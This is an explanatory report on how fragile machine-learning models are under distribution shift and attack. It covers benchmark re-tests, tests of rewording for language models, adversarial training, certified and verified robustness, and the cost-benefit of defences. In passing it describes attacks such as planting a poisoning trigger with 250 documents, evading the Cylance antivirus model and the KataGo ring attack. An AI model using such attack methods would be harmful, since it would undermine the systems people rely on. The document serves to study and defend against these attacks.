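Waymo's cars may be no worse than human drivers around school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall. People outside the company can't compare the cars with human drivers because they don't know how many buses the cars encountered.

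## Are larger and newer models less fragile?

Models have trouble with rare situations because they have had few or no examples of them. Optimists expect larger models to have less trouble because developers train them on very broad data, which makes many unfamiliar inputs familiar. The straight line through braking distances at 20 and 30 mph failed at 70 mph, but a curve through measurements at 30, 60 and 90 mph would do well there because 70 mph falls within that range, even though nobody has found a better way to predict outside the data.

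### The ImageNet re-test

By 2019 researchers had spent almost a decade comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set the same way, using photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and having paid online workers select them under the original instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% on the original test set to 72% on the 10,000 new images, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44%.

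Chance could account for only about one point of this. Another suspicion was that developers had tuned their models to the old test set by using it so often. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. The ranking hardly changed, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

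Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool. So a small difference in how people selected the photographs had lowered the best classifiers' scores by 11 points.

Models that score higher on the original test usually score higher on shifted data too, a pattern Miller and colleagues named "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Developers therefore benefit from improving ordinary accuracy, but the gap between the two scores closes slowly. Between AlexNet and the best model, accuracy on the original test rose by 26 points, while the drop in accuracy on the new images shrank by less than two.

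A model can therefore improve on shifted data either by moving up the line or by rising above it. Effective robustness measures how far above it a model is:

$$\text{effective robustness} = A_Q(f) - \beta\big(A_P(f)\big)$$

*A*<sub>P</sub> is the accuracy on the original test, *A*<sub>Q</sub> is the accuracy on the shifted data, and β is the accuracy on the shifted data that the line predicts. A model that scores 77% on the original ImageNet test should score about 65% on the new one. If it scores 70% on the new test, its effective robustness is 5 points.

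OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, came close to this example. It learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, and it classified ImageNet photographs without any training on ImageNet's own examples. It scored 76% on the original test, the same as an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. On the new test, CLIP scored 70% and the ordinary network 64%. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60% and the ordinary network 25%. CLIP had probably seen many sketches, because the internet is full of them, whereas the ordinary network had learned almost entirely from photographs. This supports the optimistic case, but it shows only that fewer inputs were unfamiliar to CLIP, not that CLIP coped better with unfamiliar ones.

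### When the ranking reverses

A line through average scores can hide groups of cases in which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In their most striking example, they trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on X-rays from the original four collections and accuracy on the new ones was 0.85, where 1 means that the points fall on a rising straight line and −1 that they fall on a falling one.

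Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table of which model got which new X-ray right. It gives each X-ray *j* a weight *s*<sub>j</sub> between 0 (leave out) and 1 (keep), then adjusts the weights to make the correlation as low as possible for a chosen number *S* of X-rays:

$$\min_{s}\;\; \mathrm{corr}\big(A_{\text{home}},\,A_{\text{new}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The second term penalises selections of the wrong size.

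| X-rays selected | Share of the new collection | Correlation, OODSelect | Correlation, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7% | −0.98 | 0.86 |
| 40,000 | 56% | −0.97 | 0.84 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 |

The researchers repeated this with tissue slides, online comments, wildlife photographs and other images. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model that performs best on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

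That is too strong at the upper end. The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The 75% refers to the 55,000 X-rays, where the correlation was −0.46. Accuracy at home therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models (0.46² = 0.21), and the best model at home need not be the worst there. For 56% of the X-rays, however, the ranking was almost reversed.

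The selection itself can produce some of this effect. Suppose model A is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and model B for 800, and their errors are independent. Both are right for 720 patients, only A for 180, only B for 80, and neither for 20. If we leave out 101 of the patients for whom only A was right, B beats A on the remaining 899, by 800 to 799. Model A then does worse on a subset of about 90% of the patients, even though it is better overall and nothing is wrong with it.

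Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the subsets with one group of models and measuring the correlation on others. In the example, a new pair of models with independent errors would show no reversal on those 899 patients. In the study, the reversal weakened but persisted, even when the two groups used different types of network. The selected images were not simply the hardest ones, since the correlation was usually near zero among the images that most models got wrong.

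So the models shared a weakness. But the researchers tested new models on the same X-rays, so they didn't show that the weakness would appear to the same extent in another batch of patients. A hospital would also need to recognise the affected patients in advance, and the clues are faint. One label for conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the whole collection. The correlation also doesn't show how many points the better models lost. In an early version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the reassuring overall pattern was "often" an artifact of averaging. They changed "often" to "can be" in the published abstract, which fits their evidence better.

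The result also applies mainly to models trained on a narrow task. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested CLIP-style models without further training, the correlation on the selected images stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as proof of robustness. The models may have already been trained on these public collections, in which case none of the images were new to them.

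### The same question in other words

Researchers can test a language model's fragility by changing a question in a way that shouldn't matter and comparing the answers. Early results were poor. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites the well-known GSM-Symbolic test, in which accuracy on school mathematics fell by up to 65% when the testers added an irrelevant sentence. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors cut the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 90% to 70% on 100 school mathematics problems.

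Changing only the names and numbers in a problem now seems to lower accuracy less. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) did this to 100 school problems, and accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 and 1.8 for Gemma 3, all fairly old models. *Magenta* (2026) paraphrased harder problems, from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The score of K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90% to 86.7%, and that of the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B from 80% to 70%. This is weak evidence that size helps, because the test has only 30 problems and the larger model solved one fewer while the smaller solved three fewer.

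Some published examples are more dramatic. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, report that rephrasing one olympiad problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and that typing errors in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. They picked these cases to show that such failures exist. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, analysed data from the same challenge and found that when a model failed, harmless changes of wording were rarely the cause (10% of cases or less).

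A more common cause, at 43%, was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to say that it had no solution. That estimate comes from only seven problems. In a separate test, one small model never pointed out a contradiction in 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them, apparently responding to the original problem instead of the altered one.

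The best evidence on current models comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tests models on 136 families of four closely related questions that people can usually answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The versions in a family differ in names, word order or picture details, and sometimes have different answers. Each model answered every version six times, without tools.

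The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each version, are all correct. Occasional mistakes lower this score sharply. If a model gets one version right on five of six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is only one in three.

| Model | Released (2026) | Single answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by November | 97.8% | 92.4% |
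| GPT-6 Astra | September | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | September | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Most of the release months come from two other works, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) and *RiskReason* (2026). Newer versions clearly did better, and Claude Fable gained 24 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The smallest models did worst, but larger models didn't always score higher. Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% on the strict measure and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, though the difference is within the margin of error. Successive models also differ in their data and training methods, so these results can't isolate the effect of size.

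The changes hardly affected average difficulty, which differed by at most 4.5 points between the original questions and their variants among the top 12 models. But when one of these models made errors in a family of four versions, it usually did so on only one of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this was rarely due to chance. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it nearly always got a version right every time or wrong every time. Reviewers had checked that all four versions in one family about spatial relations posed the same task, but 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same version. Models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined.

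These scores exaggerate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below GPT-6.2 Astra's score for single answers, and nobody tested them on the variants.

But the models get different questions wrong than people do. About 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading a picture, while people found the picture questions easiest. More reasoning time helped mainly with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A buyer who expects a model to do well on whatever people find easy will therefore look for its mistakes in the wrong places.

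Stable average accuracy can hide the same instability in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Accuracy can stay level only if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A hospital that compared only the two accuracy scores would wrongly conclude that wording didn't affect the answers.

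### Right once or right every time

Kelly and colleagues contrast these slips with the models' success in advanced mathematics, including the computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The two are easier to reconcile given how many attempts have to succeed. In mathematics, one correct proof is enough, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects the failures. If a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, it has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one proof in 50 tries (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

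A hospital needs the model to be right about each patient, and it has no checker that can reject a wrong reading of an X-ray. A model that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes across 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰). GPT-6 Luna got at least one of 16 answers right in 98.5% of the question families, but got all 16 right in only 25.6%. A checker can eliminate this gap. With a system that checked their reasoning in Lean, both K2-Horizon models solved every AIME problem in both wordings.

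Scale and newer training methods have made models more accurate on familiar tasks, on many tasks whose data differ from the training data, and on reworded questions. But the remaining errors are still unpredictable, and a model with high average skill can still have a weakness that someone can exploit, as the superhuman Go programs did.

Broad training data also omits much of what matters in a particular place. A model trained on millions of medical papers still won't have learned from them that one hospital's laboratory now returns lactate results three hours late. It could therefore misread the missing results just as a smaller model would. To find out whether it does, the hospital has to test the model on its own records, with only the data available when each prediction is due.

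## Which technical methods reduce fragility, and what do they cost?

If a model fails on a hospital's own records, engineers can train the model differently, prove limits on its behaviour, or build a system around it that handles its mistakes. Each method guards against particular kinds of change, and most of them reduce accuracy or require more computing power or staff time.

### Training on attacks

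Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against small deliberate changes. Developers attack the model while they train it, and teach it the right answers for the attacked inputs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

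Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximization represents the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

For each batch of images, the computer starts from a random change within the limit. It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 of the brightness range and ten steps of 2/255 each. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and the computer generates a new attack against the updated model for the next batch.

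Training against a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per round as normal training. Using one big step takes far less, but the model may learn to resist only that step. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with one step at an attack strength of 8/255 classified 84.89% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but 0% under a stronger attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that even a strong one-step method collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, the method did not collapse in any of four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45%. A multi-step method still did better, but required several times as much computation.

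Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, because it stops the model from using faint patterns that help it classify images. The earlier cat-and-dog model relied on such patterns and was right for more than 99% of cats. Suppose the shape of the ears identifies the animal 90% of the time, and no small change to the image can disguise that shape. A model that relies only on ears is then right 90% of the time, with or without an attacker. Compared with the earlier model, its accuracy under attack is 90% instead of almost zero, but its ordinary accuracy is about nine points lower.

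### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model for each of four tasks. Amini and colleagues built all four models in 2024, the year of the newest entries.

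| Photographs and attack limit | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Even on CIFAR-10, an easy task, an attacker can make the best defended model fail on a quarter of the pictures. The comparison with the last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best undefended models often have better designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, defended models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

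More computing power would improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and, by fitting curves to the results, predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Their best model scored 74% and took over 10²¹ calculations to train. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many.

Human accuracy on attacked images also seems to plateau near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original label, so a model marked wrong on them may have been right. The benchmark therefore overstates the remaining gap, although 75% is still well short of 90%.

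The method also works on some newer systems. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites models that answer questions about images, whose accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 60% after such training.

### Defences that only hid the weakness

Many defences published before RobustBench looked strong because they were tested with attacks that they happened to disable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives a simple attack no direction in which to change the pixel. The defence therefore scores very well in the test. But an attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding and use it to raise a value from 0.64 to 0.67, which is within the 8/255 limit. The model then receives 0.7 instead of 0.6, so the rounding has more than tripled the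 attacker's change.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients of this kind. They broke six completely and the other partly. AutoAttack therefore includes an attack that uses only the model's outputs. RobustBench also restricts the types of model it accepts and invites researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence.

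Even a sound defence's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. One method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy of 51.31% against a common 50-step attack but 42.43% against AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models built for one type of limit on input changes and found that attacks under other types exposed hidden failures. Accuracy against any given attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it.

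### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on a classifier's robustness. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how far an attacker would have to move the image, in straight-line distance:

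$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability for the runner-up. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1,

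$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the two classes. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of it, the original image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that distance is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

The system has to estimate *p*<sub>A</sub> by running the model many times. If all of 100 copies of a picture get the same label, the lower bound on *p*<sub>A</sub> is only 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.9, but running the model that many times for each picture takes a lot of computing and is too slow for a car.

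The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of photographs with σ = 0.25 and 57% with σ = 0.5, while the same type of network without noise gets about 76%. With σ = 0.25, it was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of photographs.

A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes to an image. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by only 1/255, the distance is √150,528 / 255 = 1.52, which is well outside the certified radius. A slight rotation, a sticker or a different scanner will usually change the image by a much larger distance. The certificate also applies to one image at a time, and it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large radius too.

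### Proof by bounding and branching

Formal verification can prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a region, without random sampling. For example, a network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Its output is 1.5 minus their sum, and the requirement is that the output stays positive.

In the bounding step, the verifier computes the range of each neuron. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This doesn't prove the requirement, because the calculation includes the case where both neurons equal 1 at once, which can't happen. In the branching step, the verifier splits the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is positive or zero, the second neuron is 0 and the output is at least 0.5. If *x* is negative, the first neuron is 0 and the output is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover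 every input, so the proof is complete.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons can give up to about a million cases, and 300 can give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers tighten the bounds to settle most cases without splitting them, and they process many cases in parallel on graphics chips.

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first in both years. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with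 an AI coding tool, came second in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false statements is worse than having no verifier.

| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
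| Classifiers for small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classifier for full-size photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 |

The 138 million figure should be read with caution because a few of the VGGNet-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers are a better guide to the difficulty of modern designs. Their makers deliberately limited them to two or three layers, and the models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The transformer problems allow changes of only 1/255. A language model with 375 billion parameters is about 2,700 times as large as VGGNet-16.

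The proofs are also less certain because verifiers often reason about exact numbers, while deployed networks round every calculation. Earlier competitions tolerated small discrepancies, so the judges could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. In 2026 they accepted a counterexample as a refutation only if it violated the original requirement with no tolerance, though borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

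Tarraf's 2019 description of this field as "unchartered territory" is now out of date for small networks with precise requirements. ACAS Xu, the sort of system she had in mind, has five inputs that describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, so engineers can write a rule for a whole range of encounters and prove that the network follows it. Nobody can write a rule that specifies which of a camera's possible pictures contain a pedestrian. Verifiers therefore prove that small changes to particular test photographs don't alter the label, but such a proof doesn't cover a pedestrian in snow. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

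### Training for the worst group

None of these methods targets natural shift, and adversarial training can make models more vulnerable to it. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. Adversarial training could increase the model's reliance on the shortcut if the shortcut was easier to detect than the reliable feature. It could reduce that reliance if the training data were only moderately biased or the reliable feature was easy to detect. The researchers tested this only on artificial data, but the harmful case seems to apply to chest X-rays in which the shortcut is a bold metal token and the reliable feature is a faint shadow on a lung.

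Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) aims at shortcuts directly. Developers divide the training data into groups and minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[L(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

*P*<sub>g</sub> is the distribution of group *g*. During training, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss.

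In 2019, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues ran tests on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land. A model that got all 56 wrong would lose 1.2 points of average accuracy, so standard training does little to correct those errors.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
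|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO with a strong penalty on large parameters | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The penalty matters because a large network can memorise 56 pictures, after which their training loss is nearly zero and the extra weight has no effect. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose by about 25 points, while average accuracy fell by less than one point.

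If future data are a new mixture of the same groups, the error rate can't exceed that of the worst group. The method therefore helps when a hospital's mix of patients changes. But developers have to identify and label the groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover data from a scanner outside them. Algorithms designed for entirely new settings have a poor record. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many of them, and none beat well-tuned plain training by more than about a percentage point on average.

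Collecting data from more sources is often the simpler remedy. CLIP did well on sketches because its training data came from across the internet, and Zech's pneumonia models could no longer use their shortcut when both hospitals had equal rates of disease. For a fixed budget, a developer who expects to sell to many hospitals will usually learn more from 1,000 X-rays at each of ten hospitals than from 10,000 at one. Wider collection requires contracts, privacy approvals and labels that mean the same thing everywhere.

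### Adapting after deployment

Engineers can also adapt a model once it is in use. They can correct for a change in prevalence, as Godau and colleagues did, or retrain the model on local records, as hospitals do with Epic's newer sepsis model. Some systems adapt without new labels by rescaling their inputs to match the training data.

In the earlier blood test example, healthy patients score 30, ill patients score 70, and the model calls anyone above 50 ill. With 10% of patients ill, the average reading is 34. A new analyser that reads 25 units high raises the average to 59. If the system subtracts the 25-unit difference between the averages from every reading, the model classifies every patient correctly again.

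Now suppose the analyser is unchanged but an outbreak makes three quarters of the patients ill. The average rises to 60, so the system subtracts 26 from every reading. This lowers ill patients' readings to 44, and the model classifies them all as healthy. Without adaptation, it would have classified every patient correctly. Automatic adaptation is therefore safe only if somebody knows which kind of shift has occurred.

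### Declining to answer

A model can pass doubtful cases to a person. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, the model is very confident about 600 and gets 98% of them right. It is fairly confident about 250 and gets 90% right, and it is unsure about 150 and gets 60% right. Human readers get 90% right in the fairly confident group and 86% right in the unsure group.

| The model answers | Coverage | Accuracy of its answers | Scans for people | Total errors |
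|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 100% | 90.3% | 0 | 97 |
| All but the unsure ones | 85% | 95.6% | 150 | 58 |
| Only the very confident ones | 60% | 98.0% | 400 | 58 |

Handing the hardest 150 scans to people removes 39 errors. Handing over another 250 raises the model's accuracy on the remaining scans to 98%, but the total number of errors doesn't change because people are no better than the model on those 250. A supplier that advertises only its model's accuracy on the cases it answers can make almost any model look good by having it answer less often.

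These figures also assume that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which it may not when new data differ from the training data. If the model gets only 85% of its "very confident" scans right at a new hospital, it makes 90 errors on those 600 scans instead of 12, and passes none of them on. KataGo was more than 99% confident of winning for most of the games it lost to the ring attack.

For this reason, some systems also check whether the input itself looks unfamiliar, for example by measuring its distance from the training examples. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The detector may also miss a serious shift that looks normal, such as a test result that is missing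 because the laboratory is slow.

### A simple system that takes over

In a moving car there may be no time to ask a person. Engineers can pair the learned system with a simple controller that they can test thoroughly, and a monitor that switches control to it when the car approaches a safety limit. By the earlier rule, a car at 40 mph needs 80 feet to brake. At that speed, a monitor with its own distance sensor could override the learned planner's commands and apply the brakes whenever the gap ahead falls to 80 feet plus a margin. Engineers then need to trust only the monitor, the sensor and the brakes to prevent this kind of collision.

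The gain depends on how independently the planner and monitor fail. If the planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 100, a dangerous error gets through about once in a million hours. If both rely on the same camera and the monitor misses half of the errors, one gets through every 20,000 hours. Ariane 5's backup unit did not help because it ran the same software. A person can also be wrong, as the remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

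The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. A car can often stop, though stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A cautious monitor will sometimes make the car brake unnecessarily, which annoys passengers and can cause rear-end collisions.

### Combining defences

A company may want several protections at once, but they can interfere with one another. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences in more than 700 combinations on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Besides protecting against attacks, the defences had aims such as preserving privacy, removing poisoned data, and adding watermarks (planted responses that let owners recognise a stolen copy).

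Adversarial training conflicted with watermarks that the owner had planted beforehand, and with methods that remove hidden triggers after training. But removing suspicious examples before adversarial training improved both defences by more than five points. When combined with a later defence, filtering the data before planting the watermark worked better than the reverse, probably because watermark examples are deliberately odd and a later filter removes some of them.

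A developer therefore has to test the finished combination of defences, because a list of them is not a good measure of protection. The conflicts Sharma and colleagues found may not carry over to larger models. They kept each defence's original training settings, and those settings, rather than the defences, may have caused some of the conflicts. They also counted any change above two points as interference, although they estimated that results typically vary by about three points from run to run.

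Getting the defences to work was hard. Of the 35 the researchers selected, 11 had no public code, and they set aside four that were designed for tabular data instead of images. Six of the remaining 20 failed to run because of bugs the researchers couldn't fix.

### When is a robust model worth its price?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that a robust one gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

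$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z, \quad\text{which gives}\quad z = pA$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, making it robust can raise its overall accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. Existing defenses lower accuracy on unattacked inputs by several times that amount.

Attacks often cost more than ordinary mistakes, since a fraudster who gets a loan disappears with the money. Robust models also don't stop every attack. If ρ is the robust accuracy, and *c*<sub>a</sub> and *c*<sub>n</sub> are the costs of a successful attack and an ordinary error, the robust model pays off when

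$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} > \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,\rho}$$

The best robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on unattacked inputs, and it is 75.3% accurate under attack. If 1% of inputs are attacked, a successful attack would have to do about eight times as much harm as an ordinary error for the robust model to be worth using. If one input in 10,000 is attacked, it would have to do about 780 times as much. These figures leave out training, which Raff and colleagues estimate takes 100 to over 1,000 times the normal amount of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues give a much lower figure, a ninefold increase per round, though robust models also tend to need larger networks and more data.

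Raff and colleagues prefer measures outside the model that make attacks rarer. A service can require a credit card to sign up, or retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working. Digital signatures on training examples and their labels reveal whether anyone has altered them since they were collected. A company can also check a random sample of past predictions to estimate the maximum share of inputs that are attacks. If careful review of 300 randomly chosen inputs finds no attack, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of all inputs.

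Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that a motivated attacker can take apart, where they see a robust model as one of the few workable defenses. For example, researchers studied the antivirus program Cylance on their own machines and extracted the text it associated with harmless software. When they added that text to malware, the program accepted the malware. Raff and colleagues would also want a robust model when someone has already stolen the model or its data.

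The argument is convincing for a company that has few enemies and runs its model on its own servers. It is weaker on poisoning, which Raff and colleagues class as unrealistic, because Souly and colleagues later planted a trigger with only 250 documents. Signatures don't help if the attacker wrote the web page before anyone collected it. Raff and colleagues also treat attacks that require full knowledge of the model as impractical, but anyone can download an open-weight model.

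A business's *p* can also change over time. Almost nobody used the ring attack on KataGo until researchers published it. If a bank sees no attacks this year, its model may be secure, or nobody may have tried to fool it yet.

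## What should developers and buyers do differently?

Developers and buyers can organise their work to notice failures early and limit the damage, even though a bank can't be sure whether anyone will attack its model and a hospital can't predict which laboratory change will make a risk score unreliable. Suppose a hospital wants a score that warns nurses when a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to develop sepsis.

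### Before anyone installs it

The hospital should start by writing down the operating domain, for example adults who have been on a general ward for at least an hour and have a recent blood count. The document should also set a tolerance, such as catching at least 60% of sepsis cases with at least one in five alarms correct. Developers can build the domain's limits into the software, so that a nurse sees "no score" when the blood count is missing. This guards against use in conditions that nobody checked, which is how Ariane 5 was lost. The evidence for this practice comes mainly from such accidents rather than from trials.

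Developers should record which data, code and settings produced each release. If a hospital discovers that it recorded lactate in the wrong units for a year, the developer can then find every release trained on those records. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM recommends such tracking because an error in the training data can make a model worse for every customer. It also warns that teams fool themselves when they run experiments until the results look good. If a team tests 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on different sets of 400 cases, the best will typically score about 93% by luck. The article's advice is based on experience, and it does not measure how much these habits help.

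Developers should turn every discovered failure into a test for later versions. For the sepsis score, engineers could delete lactate results from a tenth of old records, or delay all the lactate results by three hours, and check that the score stays within its tolerance. Such tests stop old faults from returning but give little protection against new variants, as KataGo's developers found with the ring attack.

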